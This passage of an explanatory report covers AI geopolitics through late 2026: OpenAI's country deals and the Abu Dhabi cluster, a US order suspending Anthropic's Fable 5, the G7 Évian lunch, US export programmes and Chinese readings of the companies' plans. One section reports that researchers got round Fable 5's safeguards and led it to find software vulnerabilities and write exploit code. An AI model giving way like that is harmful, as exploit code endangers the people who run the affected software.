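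OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over what it exports. Nobody gets access to its models' inner workings without its direct approval, even in a data centre that a partner has paid for. It reviews the risks of each new model before installing it abroad, and warns that some advanced models may be too dangerous for certain locations, so a partner could pay for a data centre and still not get the best model. OpenAI calls the result "sovereign AI capability". Kiril Evtimov, the chief technology officer of the Emirati company G42, was more guarded. On a panel with OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, he said that "this is probably as sovereign as it will get" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*).

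### The deals up to November 2026

The programme's early agreements were mostly about data centres, while the more recent ones are mostly about getting people and officials to use AI. The industry measures a data centre's size by the electricity it can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

- **United Arab Emirates, May 2025:** a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.
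- **Norway, July 2025:** a planned 230-megawatt site with the companies Aker and Nscale. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* promises priority for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, with spare capacity for users elsewhere in northern Europe.
- **United Kingdom, September 2025:** a plan for several sites with Nscale. In OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK*, the company undertook only to "explore" using up to 8,000 AI chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later.
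- **India, 2025:** a one-gigawatt initiative, which *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more* lists beside the Emirati one.
- **Malta, May 2026:** free access for citizens to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot.
- **Abu Dhabi, November 2026:** four further agreements, on government services, energy, investment and education.
- **Chile, November 2026:** a memorandum on using AI in the science ministry's paperwork, training civil servants and mentoring start-ups.

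These agreements vary greatly in how much they commit anyone to. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the Chilean memorandum is non-binding and includes no investment or purchases. A joint team will set the goals later. Chile already had its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries, and it remains free to use Chinese models as well. The US Commerce Department's export programme, in which OpenAI is an anchor partner, supports the agreement. Even so, saying that Chile has joined a coalition would overstate its commitment.

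OpenAI's move towards training and subscriptions saves money, and it could also get people to ask ChatGPT harder questions. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* compared more than 70 countries by how much reasoning ChatGPT does for each user, as a measure of how demanding people's questions are. The leading countries used three times as much per person as the lagging ones. A new data centre would not close that gap if people in a lagging country asked only simple questions. Training also matters for the rivalry with China, since a civil service that has learned to work with ChatGPT is less likely to switch to a Chinese alternative.

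Construction in Abu Dhabi began in 2025. In late October 2026, G42, the company building the cluster, still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating that year but had given no date (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of the cluster and 4% of the five-gigawatt campus planned around it. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the finished campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

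### Why the first partner was a monarchy

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies with no political parties. In 2018 an Emirati court sentenced the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison over social media posts. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother, controls G42 and is the country's national security adviser. The UAE therefore seems very poorly suited to be a partner in a programme meant to stop governments from using AI to amass control.

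The choice makes more sense as part of a bargain between the U.S. and UAE governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) records that the two countries announced a technology partnership and the five-gigawatt campus during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The UAE wanted Nvidia's chips. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. The White House said the American sites the UAE financed would be at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

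OpenAI announced its own part, the one-gigawatt cluster, a week later. G42 is building the $30 billion cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Few countries, democratic or not, could find that much money and power so quickly, so OpenAI might have waited a long time if it had insisted on a democracy for its first big project.

In public, OpenAI has mostly avoided the question of democracy. It described Stargate UAE as "rooted in democratic values", and Altman, in a statement to Fox Business (*Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*), presented the programme as work with allies and partners. Kwon said OpenAI would provide the engine and its partners the steering. That may reassure a small democracy that worries about American control, but it is worrying in the case of the Emirates, where the people steering would be the ones whose power democratic AI is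 supposed to limit.

A better defence is that the Emirates would have built data centres anyway, and if they had used Chinese equipment and models, no American company would have had any say in their use. As operators of the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle can refuse a customer or withdraw a model. The Emirates also gave up AI ties with China, which is more than Anthropic's entente has obtained from anyone. But this is an argument for American AI, and it doesn't depend on that AI being democratic.

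Most of the early criticism in Washington was about national security. Schwartz reports that China hawks objected to the Gulf projects on those grounds, and that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that the investment was "hugely beneficial for the United States". The hawks had some reason to worry about technology reaching China, because G42 had worked with Huawei and invested in Chinese companies before it gave up those ties under American pressure.

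Amodei, by contrast, worried that an undemocratic government could seize the data centres on its territory. OpenAI's control over its software would make this harder, but the government would still have the chips. But WIRED reported in July 2025 that Amodei had told Anthropic staff the company would seek investment from the Gulf, though he still opposed putting large training clusters there.

OpenAI is more exposed to this conflict of interest than Anthropic, since Abu Dhabi is both its customer and its backer. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun, was one of Stargate's first investors. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November 2026 that funds from the region were discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI's usage rules forbid some kinds of surveillance,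 but to enforce them in Abu Dhabi it might have to cut off a government whose money it needs.

So far the announced uses are mundane. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the November agreements concerns investments by Mubadala, another of the emirate's funds. Abu Dhabi also began a project to make its regulations machine-readable. *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that in the first trial, AI helps check food import applications and officials make the final decision. Approving food imports faster does not help anyone amass control. But the federal government wants AI agents working in half of its sectors, services and operations by April 2028, and some of those will be more sensitive than food.

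The project also faces a military threat from Iran that has little to do with China. After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in early 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video with a map that appeared to show the site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops.

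Reuters' sources said that by September officials were planning to spread most of the five-gigawatt campus across the country, and were considering underground halls for some of it and air defences against drones and missiles. G42 said that work was going ahead as planned. American companies can protect their models against hackers, but putting much of the coalition's computing power abroad requires someone else to defend it against missiles. In the Gulf, the US military provides part of that defence.

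### Altman's renewed pitch

In July 2026 Altman returned to the argument of his 2024 article, which he had also taken to Congress in the meantime. According to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, Altman again argued that either the United States and its allies will build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments will use it to entrench and extend their power.

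Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which anyone could download for free. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as head of strategic futures, thought it was very good and did not think distillation could explain its performance. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes him as judging it about equal, for coding, to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. That would put the American lead at roughly four to six months. Ball also warned that open development could make AI "ungovernable", though he said he might accept the open release of models that added no more risk than Kimi K3.

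Chinese open-weight models such as K3 complicate OpenAI's effort to sell sovereignty to other countries. A ministry can download K3 and run it on its own machines, and no foreign company can withdraw it. OpenAI can offer better models and much more help in using them, and it released two open-weight models of its own in August 2025. But a country that mainly wants independence may find that the Chinese offer suits it better.

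American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared it online. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei (2026) replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had never asked for one, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban would do little for OpenAI's export plan, because it would not apply to the governments OpenAI is trying to win over.

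### Three answers on chips and models

Nvidia would go further than OpenAI and sell chips to China itself. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50% in four years. His argument is largely about software. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips with the company's CUDA platform, and switching to another maker's chips takes time and money. If Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, he argues, they will learn to use Huawei's tools, and Huawei will earn the revenue to improve its chips. In time it could sell the chips and tools together to other countries. Selling to China would instead keep one of the world's largest groups of AI researchers improving an American system.

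The Trump administration has partly accepted this. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets American chips | Partner countries that Washington approves | Coalition members, and never China | Any customer the law allows, preferably including China |
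| Who gets American models | Partner governments and their citizens, through a service OpenAI controls | Customers outside Chinese ownership | Nvidia mainly sells chips, but supports open-weight models for anyone |
| What the other side gives | Money for American data centres and, in the Emirates' case, an end to AI ties with China | Safety rules, limits on its own surveillance and help in denying chips to China | Payment and, Nvidia hopes, lasting reliance on its software |
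| What China is offered | Dialogue, in Altman's 2024 article | A share of the benefits, once it changes course | Chips |

Each company recommends the policy that suits its business. OpenAI needs foreign capital and customers, Anthropic competes with Chinese models, and Nvidia wants to sell chips to everyone. These interests are a reason to check the companies' arguments carefully, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

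Nvidia's argument is hard to reconcile with the forecast Anthropic cites, in which Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's. A company that far behind cannot supply much of the world soon, even if it has the Chinese market to itself. Meanwhile, every chip Nvidia sells to China eases the shortage that holds Chinese developers back. Huang's case is stronger over ten years than over two, because in ten years sales to customers who could not buy Nvidia's chips may have helped Huawei catch up. Anyone who expects the most important advances in AI within a few years, as Amodei does, will give that longer-term risk less weight.

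Huang has also given a good reason to doubt that China would stay dependent. In July 2025, he answered critics who said Nvidia's chips could help the Chinese military by arguing that the military would not rely on American technology, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Chinese companies and their government can see the same risk. Later that year, Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips.

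OpenAI's partners face a milder version of the same risk. Most of them have friendlier relations with Washington and could not build a chip industry themselves, so depending on America may seem reasonable if it gets them better AI. But the more openly the United States uses that dependence as leverage, the more attractive a free Chinese model becomes as a backup.

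## What allied governments have made of the plans

By the end of November 2026, no group of governments had formed the coalition that Amodei or Altman described. The leaders of the G7, seven large democratic economies, had discussed one at a lunch. The United States had set up parts of one for its own reasons, including an export programme and a supply-chain agreement. Allied governments judged all this in light of the fact that Washington had abruptly cut off their access to Anthropic's best models in June.

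### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. It applied to all foreign countries equally, so it treated a British bank and a Chinese one alike. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

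The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that many weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but if its claim was right, the order denied China very little.

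The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the model returned the next day after 19 days offline. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The government approved access to Mythos for some US organisations on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials on access for partners abroad. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

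The reason for the block should worry an ally more than its length, which was only nineteen days. No ally provoked it, so none could have avoided it by behaving better. A coalition also has to treat its members better than outsiders, but this order distinguished only between Americans and everyone else. Under Amodei's plan, members accept restrictions in return for technology. That bargain is much worse for them if Washington can withdraw the technology overnight because of a dispute with an American company.

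Before the G7 summit, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, also said he wanted countries to build more AI models of their own and use a wider range of them. He blamed nobody for the suspension, but said "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Carney, a former central banker, likened reliance on a few AI models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis.

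### The lunch at Évian

The G7 leaders met 11 technology executives for lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June, while the models were still off. The meeting was private, and most of what is known about it comes from anonymous participants and OpenAI's briefings. Two sources told CNBC that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both proposed US-led international cooperation on AI (Nicol-Schwarz, 2026). Amodei wanted the countries to arrange structured access to frontier models, to trade chips and critical components among themselves while excluding China, and to work together on cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. This is close to the coalition in his June essay, though nothing reported from the lunch suggests that he pressed the leaders to limit surveillance at home.

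Altman asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) counted him among the supporters of a US-led coalition, but in his quoted remarks he mentions neither American leadership nor the exclusion of China. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, came closer to that position when he spoke to reporters afterwards. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Lehane said that the forum would be for democratic countries and that the United States would lead it. He also told his audience, which had just experienced a loss of access, that common standards would help ensure "continued access to the frontier models".

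The other leaders were friendly but mostly supported different things. Carney agreed that the United States could lead, according to Nicol-Schwarz's sources. *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that, according to Lehane, Carney compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which helps financial authorities coordinate their rules. That board includes China, and its decisions aren't binding. If Carney meant the comparison seriously, he had in mind something quite unlike an alliance to outpace China.

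Emmanuel Macron, the host, promised a platform on which "a couple of democracies" would define standards, and said better regulation was needed to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of shared security interests and argued that the EU's use of the best models was in America's interest as well as Europe's. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said Europe needed to catch up on technology (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*).

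The clearest objection came from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral. In POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), he warned that owning and enforcing the standards is a way to become "unassailable" in other countries. Mensch has a commercial interest in the matter, since Mistral competes with the American companies, but he had a point. If access to American models depends on following American standards, companies in San Francisco will have considerable influence over the rules their foreign rivals must follow.

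The lunch produced no binding commitments, Constantin noted the same day in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let selected countries or companies bypass the American restrictions and use the models for cyberdefence (*G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters story on techpartner.news, 2026). Such a scheme would be the closest thing yet to coalition membership, because it would finally separate allies from adversaries.

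Progress since then has been slow. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told his G7 counterparts that he wanted an international "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, but their chair's statement mentioned a new high-level group only as an option, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). The group would connect work that the G7 now divides among digital, cybersecurity, financial and foreign policy officials.

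The ministers preferred to build on existing schemes, such as one in which AI developers voluntarily report on their safety practices. The number of organisations reporting had risen from 19 in April 2025 to 31. In July, an article for Brookings had urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer of standards but make them enforceable. By October the ministers had agreed that a common approach was needed, but their agreement included no means of enforcing one.

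### What Washington has done in its own name

The Trump administration set out its own version of the idea in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan proposed exporting American chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". Those countries did not have to be democracies. In an executive order the same day, President Trump told the Commerce Department to create an export programme. Consortia of companies would offer foreign buyers a complete package, from chips to applications, and the government would support the best offers with financing and diplomacy.

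By July 2026 the programme had attracted 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, though officials worried that they had too few staff (NewKerala, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November the department chose 33 consortia, whose exports will get priority reviews. The programme is now called American SI Exports, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

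Being chosen does not guarantee a consortium any sales. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) notes that any federal help is conditional, and companies could apply for support for specific deals only from 30 November, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). So 16 months after the executive order, the government had a list of sellers but was only starting to consider specific exports.

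In June, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, not just approve deals that companies would make anyway. A rich Gulf state will buy American data centres without help. Federal financing could make more difference in a poorer country that would otherwise choose Huawei because it is cheaper, and such deals would be a better measure of whether the programme is building a coalition.

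Pax Silica, a declaration on supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025, resembles the entente more closely. Its signatories pledge to cooperate on everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and models, and to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". The first signatories included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. The declaration is not binding. The inclusion of two Gulf monarchies suggests that Washington chose its partners more for their money, energy and factories than for their politics. In August the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

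The government has been less consistent about denying technology to China. Three bills in Congress would tighten the controls:

- **The Remote Access Security Act**, which the House passed in January 2026, would close the gap in the law on renting American chips abroad.
- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026.
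- **The MATCH Act**, introduced in the spring of 2026, would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking machines. If they missed it, Washington would restrict their companies' sales itself.

None of the three seems to have become law by late November 2026. The MATCH Act is the most relevant to a coalition because it would use threats to make allies cooperate. Dutch and Japanese companies would lose sales in China whether or not their governments agreed with the policy.

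Meanwhile, the Commerce Department acted without Congress. In November it issued a rule that restricts AI chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who is no longer Nvidia's chief executive. The rule addresses part of the same problem as the House bill, but it works through chip sales, and a later administration could withdraw it more easily than a law.

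### Join, hedge or build

Middle powers, countries with some international influence but no frontier AI company to rival the American ones, have three options. They can join an American-led group, use Chinese open-weight models as a hedge, or build their own models.

Joining gives allied governments the best models, which matters most in cyberdefence, where a country with weaker AI than its attackers may not find its vulnerabilities before they do. A trusted-partners scheme would also reduce the risk of another sudden block, but it has the drawback Carney identified, that the United States would still decide who counted as trusted. Some partners would have leverage, unlike countries that only buy AI. The Netherlands, for example, makes machines that the American chip industry needs, and Mensch told the leaders at Évian that this kind of mutual dependence is a source of stability.

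Downloaded Chinese models offer protection against a block like the one in June, and they perform well. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that one matched a top American model on important cybersecurity tests just as the block ended. But a Chinese company can stop publishing new versions, after which the old one gradually becomes obsolete. A government that uses a Chinese model also has to supply its own safeguards and check for political bias, which Anthropic found in DeepSeek's R1. And it still needs chips to run the model, probably American ones. Keeping a Chinese model as a backup is cheap, though, and a government could do so without telling Washington.

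Building domestic AI is the most expensive choice. The Next Web lists several efforts from around the time of the block, including a $2.3 billion Canadian strategy with a national supercomputer, a proposed $5 billion fund in India and a British start-up's attempt to recruit large companies to support a national frontier model. The European Union's InvestAI initiative aims to raise €200 billion in public and private money, according to *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from the Canadian government department ISED. Only the European figure is comparable to a single year of private investment in American AI. The smaller sums might still pay for models good enough for public services, and for the skills to switch between suppliers. They would not make a country independent, because its data centres would probably use American-designed chips.

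Governments can combine these choices, as Canada has. Its prime minister reportedly accepted American leadership in June, less than two weeks after announcing a strategy to depend less on foreign computing. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he called the lack of global governance for AI an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026)). He had met Xi Jinping the day before, and according to the Canadian account, they agreed to strengthen cooperation. That account gives no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026)). This is sensible diplomacy for a country in Canada's position, but a committed member of an anti-China coalition would not behave this way.

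### Company proposals and state policy

The companies' essays are an uneven guide for foreign governments trying to work out what the United States intends. They are fairly accurate about exports. Like OpenAI, the US government wants other countries to use American AI, and it has a budget, a programme and a list of companies for that purpose. Pax Silica also includes some of the supply-chain cooperation that Amodei wanted.

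The essays would restrict China's access to technology more tightly than US policy does. Amodei would never sell advanced chips to China, whereas Trump has approved sales of the H200. Five days before Amodei asked the G7 to follow America's lead, the administration used export controls against Anthropic itself, which shows how little authority he has over the policy he was recommending. Neither he nor Altman can promise an ally access to a model, because the Commerce Department can stop their companies from providing it.

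American policy omits most of the conditions that the essays set for members. Amodei's coalition would require partners to limit their own surveillance, but neither Pax Silica nor the export programme does. American policy also has no equivalent of his eventual offer to China. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, but it is a precaution between rivals and doesn't depend on China joining anything. On the day of the lunch in Évian, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to all countries, as Quartz (2026) reported.

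## How the plans look from Beijing

Wang Yi's proposal was partly a response to coalitions that would exclude China. Amodei and Altman had been promoting such coalitions for two years, mostly in public online essays. A Chinese analyst reading them might draw some unfair conclusions, but others follow directly from what the companies have published.

### What a suspicious reader would infer

To an analyst in Beijing, denying China the chip supply chain would look like an attempt to hold back the whole Chinese economy. An advanced chip can run a model for a hospital or a car factory as well as for an army, and an export ban covers them all. How hostile the ban seems depends on whether one sees AI mainly as a weapon, which would make the chips like enriched uranium, or as something more like electricity, which would make them like generators. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the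 Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that improves a huge number of industries, while Americans fit every development into a story about AGI.

An analyst in Beijing would be right that the controls hurt ordinary businesses. But a charitable reader would not conclude that Amodei wants to keep China poor. He says he worries about what an autocratic government could do with powerful AI, and in 2024 he offered to share the medical and economic benefits.

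Amodei also wanted the coalition to make clear the disadvantages of staying out. In Beijing this sounds like pressure on other countries to drop Chinese suppliers, and that reading is largely fair, because members would have to help deny chips to China. Well before the companies made their proposals, Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had criticised countries for "forming exclusive groups" (Sheehan 2026, *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*). In principle even China could join Amodei's coalition, but it would first have to dismantle much of its surveillance state, and the Communist Party's leaders would probably see little difference between that offer and exclusion.

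Military superiority is the hardest part of the plans to present as harmless to China, because Amodei wanted democracies to have better AI even if parity would prevent conquest. He worried that powerful AI might undermine nuclear deterrence and endanger democracies, but a Chinese military planner would apply the same argument to China's own nuclear force, which is much smaller than America's. Amodei has never proposed attacking China, and he hoped that superiority would persuade adversaries not to fight. The planner could believe this and still worry, because the US government would control the weapons.

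Finally, the coalition would use its lead as leverage. Anthropic's *2028* mentions AI governance, strategic competition and trade, which are normal subjects for negotiation. Amodei seems to have larger aims. In his essays, he hoped for an "eternal 1991" and suggested using intelligence services to weaken autocracies from inside. Chinese leaders remember 1991 as the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union dissolved, and they have spent three decades trying to avoid the same fate. An analyst in Beijing would be right to conclude that Amodei would like the Chinese Communist Party to lose power.

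Not every American demand serves that purpose. If Washington used its lead to get Chinese companies to test their models for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, the party would lose nothing by agreeing. But Anthropic has not said which concessions would be enough, so the analyst has to guess and has good reason to be pessimistic.

### Containment or competition

Chinese commentators spend less time on what the plans would do than on why a company would propose them, partly because many of them doubt the stated danger and so look for another motive. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report, says AI doomsday warnings seem remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. It suggests that Beijing might deal with a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible.

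Observers in Beijing could explain the proposals in three main ways. The US government may be using its companies to contain China, the companies may be protecting themselves from cheap Chinese competitors, or the companies' leaders may sincerely believe that democracies must stay ahead.

The plainest version of the commercial explanation came after Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026, while President Trump was visiting China, as ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) noted. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed". It accused Anthropic of wanting to make itself look better by presenting Chinese progress as dependent on American chips and copied models, to get Washington to weaken its competitors, and to gain official help with sales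 abroad.

The newspaper's main evidence is the price of Anthropic's models. It cites an analysis in which they cost two to three times as much to use as comparable OpenAI models and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's, and it advises the company to charge less. It also notes that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000.

Anthropic would clearly benefit from the policies it recommends, and *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Chinese experts made the same accusation about Amodei's September essay. But the commercial explanation fits the dates poorly. Amodei proposed the entente in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek's R1 made cheap Chinese models a serious threat to American companies. The explanation also doesn't account for Anthropic's decision to stop serving Chinese-owned customers who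 were willing to pay. The newspaper also set aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals, which could be good policy even if the motive were entirely selfish.

A more detailed analysis, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), came from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. It discusses a report that Anthropic published on 4 June. Anthropic warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, and argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. A pause would require leading developers in several countries to stop together and be able to check on each other.

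The Fudan paper combines the commercial explanation with the idea of containment. On the commercial side, it notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days before the report, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. Safety distinguishes its brand. Its evidence of danger, such as Claude writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software by May, would also appeal to investors. A pause would protect the leading companies from newcomers. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a better model than any it had sold before.

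Some of this is persuasive, but the last point isn't. Anthropic had asked for the option of a joint pause and said that stopping alone would achieve much less, so it did not break a promise by releasing a model five days later. A company trying to sell shares would also be unlikely to tell investors that it may need to stop improving its product.

On containment, the authors describe how closely Anthropic works with the American state. Claude was the first frontier model authorised for the US government's classified networks. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic refuses to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the authors conclude that these limits mainly protect people in the United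 States. Their conclusion is sound on surveillance, where a Chinese reader will notice that the promise covers only Americans. It is weaker on weapons, since a ban on fully autonomous ones would also protect the foreigners they might be used against.

The US government's treatment of Anthropic is harder to fit into this account. In February 2026, after the company refused to drop the two limits, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence secretary designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic said this would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance treats the dispute as part of the company's "safety narrative". A good reputation may be worth a lot, but if even a loss that large counts as advertising, it is hard to think of anything Anthropic could do to show it is sincere.

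Much of the analysis consists of American criticism, including David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic wants to suppress cheaper open models and Altman's description of the company's approach as "fear-based marketing". Chinese analysts have taken many of their best criticisms from Anthropic's American rivals and opponents, so this distrust is not unique to China.

OpenAI has drawn milder criticism than Anthropic. Some of the sharpest criticism of OpenAI for Countries available to Chinese readers comes from a Western writer. *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*, published on the Financial Times' Chinese site, describes the leverage Washington would have if it could turn off AI around the world. Three months before the programme began, an opinion article in China Daily, a state newspaper for foreigners, argued that American technology companies and government policy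 together maintain a dominance that lets Washington control other countries. This argument could easily be extended to OpenAI's data centres, since OpenAI (2025) wrote in a paper on democratic AI that Stargate would provide a "strategic capability" to protect the national security of America and its allies.

Some Western scholars agree. The Internet Governance Project (2025) called OpenAI's policy proposals "neo-mercantilist", meaning they use trade to strengthen the state, and thought the company wanted to become a national champion under government protection.

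### Why belief seems implausible

Chinese analysts find the remaining explanation, that Amodei means what he says about democracy, the hardest to accept. Irene Zhang (2026) tries to explain why in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk. At a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang described Amodei's case for democratic dominance in AI to a Chinese attendee who had worked around the technology for years. Baffled, the man asked, "It's this straightforward?" and wanted to know if there was nothing else.

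In Zhang's account, political analysts in Beijing read the same blogs, papers and social media as their American counterparts but trust them much less. They explain what American executives and politicians do by looking at balance sheets and opinion polls. They also look for signs of a coordinated plot against China, a habit she traces to the Mao era. She says they often miss how strong American convictions are and how bitterly Americans fight among themselves, though she does not think their methods are wrong.

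One conversation in Seoul is weak evidence, though the two Chinese articles fit Zhang's description well. The analysts' caution is reasonable up to a point, because outsiders can check a company's share offering or its prices but not what its chief executive believes. Amodei could have written the same essays even if his motives were cynical.

Analysts may overlook that sincerity would not reassure Beijing. A company that only wanted to protect its sales might accept a compromise that left it with enough customers. But if Amodei sincerely doubts that autocracy is acceptable once powerful AI exists, a share of the Chinese market will not change his mind.

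Chinese engineers seem to be arriving at this more worrying view. Zhang writes that they built their careers in an international community and believed until recently that they and the Americans shared the same ideals. The engineers are furious to discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Unlike the political analysts, they accept that the American companies act out of conviction, but they increasingly think that conviction is hostility to China.

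### The engineer who mentioned Hitler

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published the best-known expression of this anger on his personal WeChat account in mid-September 2026. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI models run efficiently on chips. He expected AI to match him within six months to a year, and most of the post is about that loss and what AI will do to society.

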